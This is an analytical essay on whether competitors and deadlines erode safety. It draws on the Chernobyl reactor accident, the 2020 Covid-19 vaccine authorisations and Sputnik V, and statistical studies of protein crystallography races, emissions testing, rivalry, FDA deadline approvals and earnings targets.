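Nobody rescheduled the test for safety reasons, although the delay gave them the chance. Yuri Tregub, who led the evening shift, found the test programme vague and thought an electrician had written it. He telephoned Dyatlov at home to say he had many questions, and Dyatlov told Tregub not to start without him. Tregub did not reconnect the emergency cooling system, because this would have taken hours and the crew would then have had to disconnect it again. The IAEA's advisers thought that this did not affect the accident, but that running the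 reactor for so long without the system showed a careless attitude to safety.

The recorded margin rose from 16.8 to 26 rods as xenon decayed during the delay the grid requested. This is evidence against the claim, sometimes made, that the request filled the reactor with xenon. The delay more plausibly did harm by leaving the test to the night shift, which began it less than an hour and a half after coming on duty. Dyatlov insisted that everyone taking part had received a briefing.

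The test programme specified a power of 700 to 1,000 megawatts, and at five past midnight the reactor was at 720. The power then fell further, and the witnesses disagree about why. Tregub and the station's shift supervisor, Rogozhkin, said that Dyatlov ordered a reduction to 200 and that Alexander Akimov, who led the night shift, objected. Dyatlov denied giving the order and suspected Rogozhkin. According to *Prelude*, the vibration measurements needed low power, which is a possible reason for the reduction that has nothing to do with haste.

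At 00:28 Leonid Toptunov, the engineer at the reactor controls, was switching from one automatic control system to another when the power fell to 30 megawatts. The commission could not establish the cause. The reactor was due to shut down that night anyway, so the crew could have abandoned the test. Instead they withdrew more rods to overcome the xenon, and by about 1 a.m. they had steadied the power at 200 megawatts. Dyatlov wrote that this was enough for the test, which should have taken half an hour. The IAEA's advisers judged that the staff "did not stop and think" and had changed the test conditions on the spot to suit the reactor's new state.

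Dyatlov argued that once the power had fallen, pressing the emergency button would have destroyed the reactor with or without the test. The commission tentatively agreed that from about 00:30 the staff probably could not have used the emergency system without damaging the core. Calling off the test may therefore have been safe only before the power fell, when the staff had the least reason to think anything was wrong.

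At 01:23:04 the operators cut off steam to the turbine. For the next half minute the instruments recorded nothing that required action. At 01:23:40 someone pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the commission could not determine why. Several witnesses remembered Akimov ordering the shutdown, while one engineer recalled Toptunov shouting that the power was rising fast. Three seconds after the button was pressed, alarms showed the power surging, and within another six seconds the fuel channels were bursting.

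### Rule-breakers or a bad reactor

The list of violations that the Soviet delegation gave the IAEA in 1986 had shrunk by 1992. No rule had forbidden running below 700 megawatts, although the IAEA's advisers thought there should have been one. The chief engineer had the authority to let the crew disconnect the emergency cooling system. The violations still on the list included running with too small a reactivity margin, pushing some of the pumps beyond their permitted flow and leaving a water-level alarm at the wrong setting.

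Dyatlov thought even the crew's failure to notice the low rod margin was understandable. The equipment for measuring it took about five minutes per reading and was useless when conditions were changing, and at low power an operator might have to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour. He concluded that the reactor alone caused the accident. The commission partly supported him. It noted that if an RBMK at full power with a permitted margin of 26 rods had automatically reduced its output, then an hour or so later it could have been running at 200 to 300 megawatts with a margin below 15. Shutting it down then could have repeated the disaster without any test or bad decision by the crew.

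Others put more weight on pressure from above. Grigori Medvedev travelled to Chernobyl soon after the accident and wrote *Chernobyl Notebook*. Sergei Zalygin's preface to the book commends him for describing the "disastrous overbearing pressure in the command system". That phrase may well describe how Soviet institutions worked, but it does not identify anyone who ordered the test to go ahead that night.

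The IAEA's advisers took a middle position but still called the operators' critical actions "most ill judged". The November 1985 run supports their view a little, because it followed almost the same programme on the same reactor without harm. The test could therefore be done without an accident in some conditions, and the commission thought the accident might not have happened at 700 megawatts, though nobody had done the calculations. The reactor had also become more dangerous over its first years of service. Fresh RBMK fuel came with extra absorbers, and the feedback from steam grew stronger as the fuel burned and operators removed them. Over the same years, uneventful operation made the staff more confident.

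The night crew were probably not under much schedule pressure in the strict sense, because they did not know that the emergency button could harm them. Kazachkov feared for his job, but he also did not think a low margin could cause an explosion. The designers knew much more, and they made the more important decisions about waiting.

### The plan and the design

In September 1966 the Soviet government decided to build 11.9 gigawatts of nuclear power by 1977, including 8 gigawatts from eight RBMK reactors. The responsible ministry approved the technical design of the first RBMK in October 1967, a year after the government ordered the series.

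Planners for Chernobyl compared three reactors and found that the RBMK had the worst engineering and economic prospects. The two ministries in charge chose a gas-cooled reactor in 1968 but switched to the RBMK in June 1969 because industry could supply its equipment more easily. Designers did not revise the technical design for any later unit. A government set on reaching a target had good reason to prefer a reactor it could build at once, and this decision affected Chernobyl far more than any timetable in April 1986.

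Concern for electricity output also influenced the emergency system. Dropping all the rods at once would have suddenly taken a large power station off the grid, so the designers made the system reduce power gradually in most emergencies and drop all the rods only if the plant lost all its power. The commission concluded that the designers had judged the system by how well it served the electricity supply rather than by how well it kept the reactor safe. The dangerous steam feedback also came partly from the wish to get as much energy as possible from the fuel.

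There is less evidence that construction was hurried. The plant went up "sometimes slowly, sometimes in an emergency mode", according to Scientific Russia, and work sped up after the first unit opened in 1977. Builders began Unit 4 in April 1979, and it started up in November 1983. Rushed building can leave bad welds and missing parts, but the faults that mattered most on 26 April were in the design.

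The designers had several warnings.

- In November 1975 an accident at the Leningrad plant, the first with an RBMK, released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect. A commission set up the next year recognised that the reactor's design was involved, and the Kurchatov Institute wanted an additional, faster shutdown system. Nobody had installed one at Chernobyl by 1986.
- In February 1977, two years before work on Unit 4 began, the chief designer proposed inserting some short rods from below during an emergency, which would have offset the effect of the graphite. Most RBMK units, including Unit 4, never adopted the idea.
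- In late 1983 engineers found the rod fault not only at Ignalina, in Lithuania, but also during the start-up of Chernobyl Unit 4 itself. The start-up commissions proposed redesigning the rods and limiting how many the operators could withdraw, but none of their proposals took effect before the accident.

The last of these warnings came within weeks of the day Bryukhanov is supposed to have certified the tests. If Unit 4 had to open by the end of the year, the deadline could have mattered most then. But no document shows that anyone kept quiet about the rods because of the deadline, and the fault remained for more than two years after it passed. The commission thought the designers knew of the danger but had never calculated how bad it could be. According to the IAEA's advisers, many people apparently believed the conditions in which the fault would matter could never arise.

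Corrections were available. Less than a month and a half after the explosion, officials announced the main technical measures for the remaining RBMKs, including extra absorbers, a larger minimum margin and a rule keeping nearly all the rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core. Engineers later cut the rods' insertion time to 12 seconds and added a separate system that worked in 2.5 seconds. Waiting for these changes before opening Unit 4 would have meant less electricity and somewhat lower fuel efficiency. Restricting how far operators could withdraw the rods would have been much easier, since it mainly required new instructions.

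### Nobody to answer to

A competitor would have made delay more expensive for the Soviet reactor industry, but it might also have made a dangerous reactor harder to sell. Auditors had made a similar argument about Thiokol's boosters. The Soviet Ministry of Power ran the RBMKs, but another ministry designed and supplied them, and the government decided which reactors to build. The Ministry of Power paid little attention to repeated signs of instability in its reactors and did not demand thorough investigations.

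The IAEA's advisers concluded that the regulatory system had been unable to counter pressure for production. Until 1984 the committee that supervised nuclear safety was part of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which was also responsible for the design of the RBMK. Safety rules from the 1970s required designers to list every departure from the rules and obtain permission for each. The Shteynberg commission found several serious departures at Unit 4, but the designers had listed none, and officials had approved the safety report in 1975. The managers at Chernobyl did not need outside approval for the turbine test.

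A monopoly can answer to an independent inspector and a free press, so the lack of a competitor did not make any of this inevitable. But the Soviet state owned the designer, the operator and the newspapers, and it employed the inspectors. Secrecy kept even the operators at Chernobyl from learning what caused the Leningrad accident. Knowing the causes might have taught them to treat a low margin as a danger. Dyatlov remarked that the designers would have had trouble finding operators if they had been open about the rods.

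The same arrangement protected the design after the explosion. On 1 May 1986 V. P. Volkov, head of a Kurchatov Institute research group on RBMK safety, wrote to the institute's director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, attributing the accident to the reactor, and he soon took the argument to the country's leaders. In June Aleksandrov, whose institute had been the reactor's scientific adviser, chaired two meetings that attributed the accident solely to staff mistakes. In August the delegation to the IAEA left out the fault in the rods. Western analysts, trying to explain the rapid rise in power, were apparently the first to suggest the fault in public, and Soviet experts acknowledged it at a conference in Vienna the following year.

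## Covid-19 vaccines: rivals that agreed to wait for safety data

In 2020, the developers of Covid-19 vaccines faced both competitors and a political deadline, but those supplying the United States waited for safety data, and the race did not end in disaster.

Companies racing to develop a Covid-19 vaccine stood to earn billions of dollars. Pfizer, working with the German firm BioNTech, and its rival Moderna both began their phase 3 trials on 27 July 2020. Phase 3 is the last and largest stage of testing, in which tens of thousands of volunteers receive either the vaccine or a placebo. In 2021, Pfizer sold about $37 billion of its vaccine and Moderna sold about $18 billion. Merck abandoned its own candidates in January of that year.

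The deadline was the presidential election of 3 November. At a rally on 3 September, President Trump said a vaccine might arrive before the end of October, adding that he wanted it to save people and not because of the election, as The Washington Times (2020) reported. Four days later he told reporters that it might come "before a very special date", according to Good Morning America. The election date was fixed, but the president could have stopped asking for a vaccine before it. This made it an internal deadline for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the drug regulator within his own government. He did not have the same authority over the companies, though they had reasons to want his goodwill.

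### From the pledge to the authorisation

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 September | Nine companies pledge to wait for phase 3 results |
| 6 October | FDA publishes its two-month standard |
| 16 October | Pfizer rules out applying before the third week of November |
| 3 November | US presidential election |
| 9 November | Pfizer announces the first efficacy result |
| 20 November | Pfizer applies for emergency authorisation |
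| 2 December | UK authorises Pfizer's vaccine |
| 11 December | FDA authorises Pfizer's vaccine |

According to Dyer's *Covid-19*, the chief executives of AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi signed the pledge. They promised to seek approval or emergency authorisation only after a phase 3 trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. PharmTech's *Vaccine Developers Pledge to Stand with Science* reported that the trial also had to meet the requirements of expert regulators such as the FDA.

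The pledge set no minimum period of safety monitoring and no penalty for breaking it, and the leading companies did not offer to wait for the others. According to the House of Representatives' Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, only three companies had begun a phase 3 trial in the United States at the time, so most of the signatories could not yet have done what they were promising not to do.

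The FDA can issue an emergency use authorisation, which allows people to use a medical product during a declared emergency, before full approval. The law requires little more than a reasonable belief that the product may work and a judgement that its benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) recommended a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose, meaning that at least half the participants should have been followed for that long. The agency also asked for an estimated efficacy of at least 50 percent and at least a month of safety data on well over 3,000 vaccinated people, and it planned to hold a public meeting of outside advisers before any authorisation.

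Krause and Gruber (2020), two FDA vaccine officials, explained the choice of two months in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. They wrote that harmful reactions plausibly linked to vaccines generally begin within six weeks, so two months would leave time to notice and evaluate them. It would also give an early indication of whether protection was fading. The FDA normally wants at least six months of safety data before full approval, and the World Health Organization had proposed three months of efficacy data for its own emergency listing. Some of the FDA's outside advisers worried that two months was too short, according to an FDA presentation (2020).

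Stephen Hahn, the head of the FDA, later told the subcommittee that his staff had informally given companies the two-month figure during the summer. Publishing it was harder because it made an authorisation before the election almost impossible. According to officials quoted in *How the F.D.A. Stood Up to the President* (Kaplan, LaFraniere and colleagues, 2020), Mark Meadows, the president's chief of staff, phoned Hahn on 23 September and told him to drop the guidance. That evening the president called the guidance "a political move". Another official told the reporters that Meadows worried only about confusing companies in the middle of their trials.

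FDA scientists then put a condensed version in an appendix to the briefing papers for an advisory meeting, and posted the papers online on the morning of 6 October. The White House cleared the full document later that day. The subcommittee's Democratic majority wrote this account and relied heavily on Hahn, who had an interest in appearing to have resisted, but the emails and text messages the subcommittee obtained support this order of events.

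On 16 October Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, wrote in *An Open Letter from Pfizer Chairman and CEO Albert Bourla* that the company might know by the end of the month whether its vaccine worked, but would not apply for authorization until it had the safety data, probably in the third week of November. Medical Xpress (2020) reported that Moderna had already given 25 November as its earliest date for applying.

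Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine appeared to be more than 90 percent effective, based on 94 cases of Covid-19 in its trial. The president accused the FDA and his opponents of holding back the news until after the election. There was some reason to ask about the timing, because Pfizer had dropped a planned first analysis at 32 cases after discussions with the FDA, and had left swabs in storage while those discussions went on. A result in October would have helped the president politically, but under the two-month standard it would not have let Pfizer apply any sooner.

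Pressure on the FDA resumed after Pfizer applied. When the UK became the first Western country to authorise the vaccine, Meadows summoned Hahn and Peter Marks, the FDA's senior vaccine regulator, to his office. On 11 December, according to press reports that the subcommittee found consistent with Hahn's testimony, Meadows told Hahn to resign if the FDA did not authorise the vaccine that day. The outside advisers had already met, and Hahn had told Meadows the previous evening that the agency would authorise it. The threat may have brought the authorisation forward by hours, but the companies had collected the safety data weeks earlier.

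### What the wait bought and what it cost

Pfizer's trial had about 44,000 participants, half of whom received the vaccine. A median follow-up of two months therefore meant that about 11,000 vaccinated people had been followed for at least that long. If none of them had suffered a particular serious reaction, then by a standard statistical rule of thumb the true rate was probably below about 3 in 11,000, or 1 in 3,700. In 100 million people, that could still mean up to 27,000 cases.

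The standard could therefore reveal a fairly common danger but not a very rare one. AstraZeneca's and Johnson & Johnson's vaccines caused a rare clotting disorder, which doctors recognised only in spring 2021, after millions of people had received the vaccines. A few more weeks of monitoring in trials of this size would probably not have revealed it.

Waiting mainly harmed people who might have had the vaccine sooner, some of whom probably died because of the delay. By mid-November, Covid-19 was killing more than 1,000 Americans a day. Pfizer applied eleven days after its first efficacy result, so the safety standard delayed its application by at most eleven days, or about three weeks if the company could have had a result at the end of October.

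Waiting did less harm because companies kept manufacturing in the meantime, which let the first shipments go out within days of authorisation, and because distribution was slow. By 30 December the government had delivered about 12.4 million doses of the two authorised vaccines to the states, which had given only about 2.8 million of them. An earlier start would still have helped the first recipients, many of them health workers and nursing-home residents.

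The rule from the first section is hard to use for weighing the delay against the risk, because much of the harm from a bad vaccine would have come from people refusing good ones. Krause and Gruber thought cutting the minimum follow-up "could destroy the scientific credibility" of any emergency authorisation. If the loss of credibility had put off even a few percent of the adults who later accepted a vaccine, the resulting deaths could easily have exceeded those from a three-week delay. Nobody can check that estimate, but it explains why people who wanted to save lives quickly could favour waiting.

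### Why the companies could afford to wait

Companies, regulators and outsiders could all check whether a trial had met the standard, because a median follow-up of two months can be counted. Pfizer could forecast a month ahead when it would get there. The standard had some flexibility, and *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (Mezher, 2020) reports that Marks said seven weeks would not be a problem. Thiokol's engineers had no comparable limit for cold O-rings, and they had to prove that the launch was unsafe in order to stop it, whereas the vaccine companies had to prove that their product was safe.

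The FDA also applied the standard to every company, so Moderna could not reach American patients first by monitoring its volunteers for less time than Pfizer. The document was formally only a recommendation, but the agency that wrote it would decide every application. The companies had therefore pledged to do roughly what the regulator was going to require anyway, which makes the pledge weaker evidence of voluntary restraint than it seems.

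Some companies also had a competitive reason to support the rule. Kaplan and colleagues reported that Johnson & Johnson and Merck both called for the FDA to publish it. Both were well behind Pfizer and Moderna, so they lost almost nothing from a rule that held up the leaders in November. Pfizer's support is more telling, because it had the most to lose. On the day the guidance came out, Bourla rejected the president's claim that vaccine developers had complained about it, according to BioCentury's *Pfizer’s Bourla, FDA’s Hahn say science, not politics, should drive COVID vaccine* (2020). Dawn reported that he also said Pfizer would never discuss the guidelines with the White House, because this could undermine the agency's independence.

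Advance purchases further reduced what companies stood to lose by waiting. Through Operation Warp Speed, the US government ordered vaccines from several companies before anyone knew whether they worked. The table uses figures from the Congressional Research Service (2020), which advises Congress, and WGCU (2021), a Florida broadcaster.

| Company | Value of contract | Doses |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | $1.9 billion | 100 million |
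| Moderna | $3.1 billion, plus $955 million for development | 200 million |
| AstraZeneca | $1.2 billion | 300 million |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion | 100 million |

By the end of 2020 the government had committed about $13 billion to six companies, including Sanofi and Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Janssen, according to the GAO. Some of this money paid for development or for production that would be wasted if a vaccine failed. Moncef Slaoui, the programme's scientific head, recalled that Pfizer wanted no money in advance but wanted to know there would be a market if its vaccine worked.

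With that assurance, a short delay postponed Pfizer's income without giving it to Moderna. At an assumed interest rate of 5 percent a year, receiving $1.9 billion three weeks late costs about $5.5 million. Governments also wanted far more vaccine than anyone could make in the first months, so a company that arrived two or three weeks after its rival could still sell everything it produced. Boeing's order backlog gave it similar protection in 2018, but it kept its production line running. The vaccine companies also needed the FDA's authorisation before they could deliver doses to the public, so they could not collect the money by skipping the safety data.

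Finally, one unsafe vaccine could have hurt every maker. An American who suffered a serious reaction, or read about one, might refuse all Covid-19 vaccines and perhaps childhood vaccines too. FDA officials also worried about such refusals. GlaxoSmithKline, Merck, Pfizer and Sanofi all had large vaccine businesses to protect. Competitors do not always share losses like this. When a 737 MAX crashed, passengers had little reason to distrust the A320neo, and Airbus stood to gain.

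The president's deadline probably strengthened this motive. Polls in 2020 showed growing distrust of the first vaccines, and an authorisation just before the election would have looked political even if the data were good. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard professor who studies the FDA, told the reporters that very few people in industry would want to seem to be working to the president's timetable. A company gains less from being first if being early makes customers suspicious, so the political date gave the companies a reason to act together that ordinary competition would not have given them.

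### Sputnik V

Russia's health ministry registered a vaccine on 11 August 2020, before its phase 3 trial had begun. The Gamaleya Institute in Moscow had developed the vaccine and tested it on 76 volunteers. President Vladimir Putin announced the registration himself, and the vaccine's promoters named it Sputnik V after the satellite with which the Soviet Union had beaten the United States into space in 1957.

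The day before registration, an association of companies that run clinical trials in Russia urged the health minister to postpone it until phase 3 was complete. He had the power to do so, and no American or European regulator could overrule him if he refused. The Gamaleya Institute also belonged to his ministry, which made the government the vaccine's owner, regulator and main customer, much as the Soviet state had been for the RBMK reactor. The nine companies had promised to satisfy regulators like the FDA, but they and the Russian government did not answer to a common regulator.

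Registering its vaccine four months before the American authorisation brought Russia publicity but gained it little time. The certificate was conditional, and large-scale vaccination in Moscow began on 5 December, three days before the UK's first vaccinations outside a trial. By then Gamaleya had early phase 3 results. On 11 November, two days after Pfizer's announcement, it had announced an efficacy of 92 percent, based on only 20 cases.

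Sputnik V seems to have worked well, and no safety disaster followed. In February 2021 its developers reported in *The Lancet* that it was 91.6 percent effective, based on an analysis of nearly 20,000 trial participants. Outside scientists found inconsistencies in the published figures and complained that they could not see the underlying data. But Zoltán Vokó and colleagues, who compared five vaccines in use in Hungary in early 2021, independently estimated that Sputnik V was about 86 percent effective against infection, roughly the same as Pfizer's and Moderna's.

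This doesn't show that registering it in August was a good decision. The ministry could not have known then how the large trial would turn out, and other vaccines with promising early results failed. CureVac, a German company using the same general technology as Pfizer and Moderna, reported in June 2021 that its vaccine was 48 percent effective, just below the FDA's minimum.

The developers' lack of openness hurt Sputnik V, although the effect of early registration is difficult to separate from that of later problems. About 70 countries authorised the vaccine, but neither the European Medicines Agency nor the WHO did so during the pandemic. WHO inspectors found faults at one of the factories, and Slovakia's regulator said in April 2021 that the doses it had received did not match those described in *The Lancet*. Production of the second dose, which used a different virus from the first, also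 fell behind, so buyers abroad had to wait.

In a February 2021 poll by the Levada Center, an independent pollster, about six in ten Russians said they did not want the vaccine. By mid-2021, only about one in eight Russians had completed a course of any Covid-19 vaccine, compared with nearly half of Americans. Many Russians distrusted their health authorities long before 2020, so the hurried registration can explain only part of the gap.

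## What studies of many organisations find

Accident reports leave out the organisations that faced the same pressure and came to no harm. Statistical studies can partly fill this gap because they compare thousands of projects, firms or decisions, most of which ended without disaster. Economists and psychologists have studied competitors and deadlines this way, but nearly always separately, in different industries and with different measures of harm.

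### Racing to publish a protein

The most thorough study of competition concerns biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They grow a crystal of the protein, photograph it with X-rays and fit a model of the molecule to the data. Spending more time on the crystal and the model usually gives a better result, but whoever publishes first gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) analysed 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each structure on how detailed the X-ray data are and how well the model fits them, which is a more objective measure of careful work than most fields have.

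Hill and Stein expected competition to be fiercest over the most important proteins. They used only facts known beforehand, such as the protein's organism and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how many citations each structure would earn. They called this prediction the structure's potential, and compared structures at the 90th percentile with those at the 10th. Two teams were racing for the same structure in about 10 percent of the high-potential cases and 6 percent of the low-potential ones. Scientists finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner, but those structures scored 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality. If the scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a typical structure from the middle of the range to the bottom quarter.

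Adjusting for the size of the molecule shrank the quality gap by only about a tenth, so the greater difficulty of important proteins probably doesn't explain most of it. Individual scientists also did worse work on their own more important projects. The best check came from structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job was to map as wide a variety of proteins as possible. They published only 19 percent of their structures in journals, compared with 83 percent for other scientists, so they had much less to gain from being first. They and the ordinary laboratories did equally good work on low-potential proteins. Quality fell for both on high-potential proteins, but it fell further in the ordinary laboratories.

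| Comparison | Time to finish | Quality score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| High against low potential, ordinary laboratories | 2.5 months shorter | 0.7 lower |
| The same, minus the pattern in structural-genomics groups | over 4 months shorter | 0.4 lower |
| Structures in a known race against the rest | about 5 months shorter | 0.02 lower |
| Human proteins against others, as a stand-in for competition | about 2 months shorter | 0.2 lower |

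The third row does not fit the theory well, because structures that ended in a race were almost exactly as good as the others. Hill and Stein argue that this measure is too crude. It counts only races in which both teams had nearly finished, but scientists rarely know whether they have a competitor and respond to the fear of one. In a survey experiment that supports this argument, scientists who were led to believe that a project was very competitive said that they would work faster and make fewer quality checks. But the main estimates depend on indirect signs of competition. If important proteins are difficult in some way that is not reflected in their size, the true effect is smaller than 0.7 and perhaps smaller than 0.4.

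The structural-genomics groups also hurried, because they wanted their results in the public archive as soon as possible. On average they finished more than a year sooner than ordinary laboratories, largely because they seldom had to write a paper, and their work was no worse. They also had larger teams and tended to work on smaller proteins. Of these studies, this one comes closest to comparing people who hurry because a rival might beat them with people who hurry because their organisation wants quick results. As the prize grew, the ordinary laboratories' work got worse relative to theirs. The comparison is not a clean test of deadlines, because nothing suggests that the structural-genomics groups had a fixed date for each protein.

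Losing such a race does less harm than scientists' behaviour might suggest. A companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), found that a team beaten to publication received 21 percent fewer citations and was less likely to appear in a top journal. Even among the most important structures, only a little over one in ten ended in a race. If taking more time had made the winners lose all of those races, average citations for these structures would have fallen by about 2 percent. That figure understates the risk, because working more slowly also gives competitors further behind a chance to catch up, and missing a top journal can matter a great deal to a young scientist. Still, scientists may overestimate how much they would lose to a competitor.

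Most of the lost quality was recoverable, because other teams later solved many of the same structures again and did it better, at about $120,000 each. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion in total since 1971. Boeing could also correct MCAS, but only after people had died.

### When customers want the corner cut

Many American drivers must have their cars' exhaust tested by a private garage, which they choose themselves. The tests are meant to get polluting cars repaired, and passing a car that should fail is illegal, but drivers want their cars to pass. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million tests from more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed more cars. They were also more likely to lose the customers they failed, which gives them a reason to be lenient.

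The sample is very large, but garages were not randomly assigned to busy or quiet areas. They cluster where there are many cars, and those areas may differ in the age of the cars or in how well people maintain them. The researchers also infer leniency from the pass rate rather than observing mechanics cheat. The second finding strengthens the case that competition causes leniency, because it shows how this could happen and would be hard to explain by the age of the cars.

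The researchers expected the problem to be worst where garages could not compete freely on price, because a garage that cannot offer a cheaper test can still offer an easier one. Similarly, airlines wanted less pilot training for the 737 MAX, and Boeing sold them a plane that required less. Competition makes companies give customers what they want, which includes safety only if customers want it and can tell whether they are getting it.

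Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions led another group of researchers to study cheating among carmakers. They used measurements of emissions on the road, where a car could not detect that it was being tested. According to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*, their models included the strictness of the emissions standard and the strength of competition, measured by the carmaker's market share and the number of similar models available to buyers. Stronger competition was associated with more cheating. This is one of the few studies to include competition and an imposed requirement in the same analysis, but the requirement was not a deadline, and a few more months would help a carmaker meet an emissions limit only if it used them to redesign the engine.

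### Familiar rivals

So far, "rival" has meant any competitor who gains if one waits. Some psychologists use the word only for a competitor one has a history with, which makes beating them matter more than the money or points at stake. Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues (2016) asked in *Whatever it takes* whether people behave worse towards such a rival than towards an ordinary competitor.

The researchers began with 2,788 matches in Serie A, Italy's top football league, from 2002 to 2009, and treated two teams from the same city as rivals. Referees showed an average of 6.03 yellow cards in matches between rivals and 4.25 in other matches, a difference of about 42 percent. Red cards averaged 0.50 a match between rivals and 0.33 in other matches. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the size of the crowd, how close the teams were in the league table and how strict the referee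 usually was. But rivalry explained only about 1 percent of the variation in yellow cards, and referees may show cards more readily in a local derby because they expect trouble.

The researchers then ran experiments in which they could choose the opponent. They told students at Ohio State University that they were playing a short game with a student elsewhere, and that a lie would probably earn them 80 cents instead of 40. After exclusions, 12 of 24 students (50 percent) lied when the supposed opponent was at the University of Michigan, Ohio State's great sporting rival, compared with 5 of 41 (12 percent) when the opponent was at Berkeley or Virginia. With so few students, the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

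In a second experiment, 101 adults recruited online imagined selling equipment to another car dealer. Of those told the buyer was an old rival, 56 percent misled him about the offers they already had, compared with 33 percent of those facing a dealer they barely knew. Most of the difference came from vague exaggeration, as nearly the same proportions gave a false figure, 28 and 24 percent respectively.

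These studies measured fouls and lies, and none of them measured safety. *Going for it on fourth down* (2018) comes closer, because it measured willingness to take risks. Its title refers to a gamble in American football, in which a team tries to keep the ball when it could safely kick it away. In the paper's archival study and laboratory experiment, rivalry made people more willing to take risks, partly by focusing them on what they could gain. The researchers had thought rivalry might instead make people more cautious, since people who feel threatened often fall back on what they know.

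If this carries over to companies, some of the pressure to match a rival has nothing to do with lost sales, and a manager could resist it without losing any. A chief executive who has spent a career trying to beat Airbus may feel a delay more keenly than its effect on orders justifies. But it may not carry over, because a board of directors has lawyers, engineers and months to think, whereas a defender in a derby has about a second. Evidence on ordinary competition is also mixed. Kilduff and colleagues cite a business simulation in which students paid more illegal kickbacks when they were competing, but also a survey in which salespeople who saw their markets as more competitive were less inclined to behave unethically. Firms that meet in several markets sometimes compete less aggressively, because each can retaliate against the other elsewhere.

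### Medicines approved just before a deadline

The best-known evidence on deadlines comes from the FDA, which has worked to its own review deadlines since the 1990s. Drug companies pay fees towards the cost of reviewing their products. In return, the agency promised to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. These count as internal deadlines here because the FDA and Congress could agree to change them, and no competitor gains if a review runs late.

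In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had more safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. The odds that a manufacturer would withdraw such a drug for safety reasons were about five and a half times as high. Few drugs are withdrawn, so the plausible range was wide, from 1.3 times to nearly 28.

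The FDA objected at once. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the agency could not reproduce the numbers from its own records, and that Douglas Throckmorton, deputy director of its drug centre, said it approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, the drugs approved at other times are a small and perhaps unusual group, and so a poor comparison. KFF Health News reported that Janet Woodcock, who ran the centre, denied that the deadlines affected safety at all.

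In July Carpenter and his co-authors acknowledged errors that the FDA had found, but said that the agency's records also contained errors, and kept their conclusion. In the corrected data for 1993 to 2005, 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. That is about 13 drugs, so reclassifying a few of them would noticeably change the result. In 2012 Carpenter and a larger group of colleagues published a fuller analysis in the *American Journal of Political Science*. They again found that approvals bunched before the deadlines and that these drugs had more problems afterwards.

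Drugs with difficult safety questions take longer to review, so some would reach the deadline even if reviewers never hurried. This is less of a problem because the comparison group includes drugs that overran the deadline, and the hardest cases should be among those. But a reviewer who lets a drug overrun may also have asked the company for more data, which would make the drug safer for reasons other than the lack of deadline pressure.

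Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li avoided part of this problem in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021). They found that regulators in several countries approve unusually many drugs in December, at the end of each month and just before national holidays. No law sets these dates, and there is no particular reason for difficult drugs to be ready then. Drugs approved in these surges had more reports of serious side effects, including deaths. Cohen, Gurun and Li think regulators want to finish pending work before these dates. If this is right, a deadline can lead to harm even when nobody has imposed it and missing it has no consequences. This is a weaker kind of pressure than NASA's managers felt over 19 February 2004.

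This is still not proof, because doctors report side effects unevenly and companies may choose when to submit their weaker applications. But a pattern around arbitrary dates is harder to attribute to other causes than one around a review deadline.

### Hitting the earnings forecast

In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel studied a different kind of target, the profits that stock-market analysts forecast for large American companies. A company that falls slightly short of its forecast can see its share price drop. They combined these forecasts with injury records that workplaces reported to the federal safety regulator. About one worker in 24 was injured or fell ill in years when a company just met or narrowly beat its forecast, compared with about one in 27 in other years, so the rate was roughly 12 percent higher.

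Companies that comfortably beat their forecasts and companies that missed them both had fewer injuries than companies that only just met them. This counts against the idea that injuries rise simply because successful companies are busier or failing companies are more careless. In years when companies only just met their forecasts, employees had heavier workloads and companies cut discretionary spending. The difference in injuries was larger where unions were weaker. Managers who delayed maintenance or added overtime in the last weeks of the year would produce these results, but so would an unexpected rush of orders that raised profits just enough to meet the forecast.

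An earnings forecast is only loosely an internal deadline. Outsiders write it, although managers usually guide them towards a figure. Managers can choose to miss it, but shareholders punish them if they do. The managers at Renton who refused to pause the 737 line in 2018 cited the share price as one reason, so the study describes something close to what happened there. However, it cannot measure the risk of a crash. A shortage of time might cause both a sprained back and a faulty flight-control system, or the two might have little to do with each other.

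### Airlines after 1978

Until 1978 the US government decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Congress then ended most of these controls. Airlines began competing hard on price, and some went bankrupt. The rate of fatal accidents on American airlines went on falling through the 1980s, much as it had before. If competition generally made companies unsafe, the rate should have risen, or at least stopped falling.

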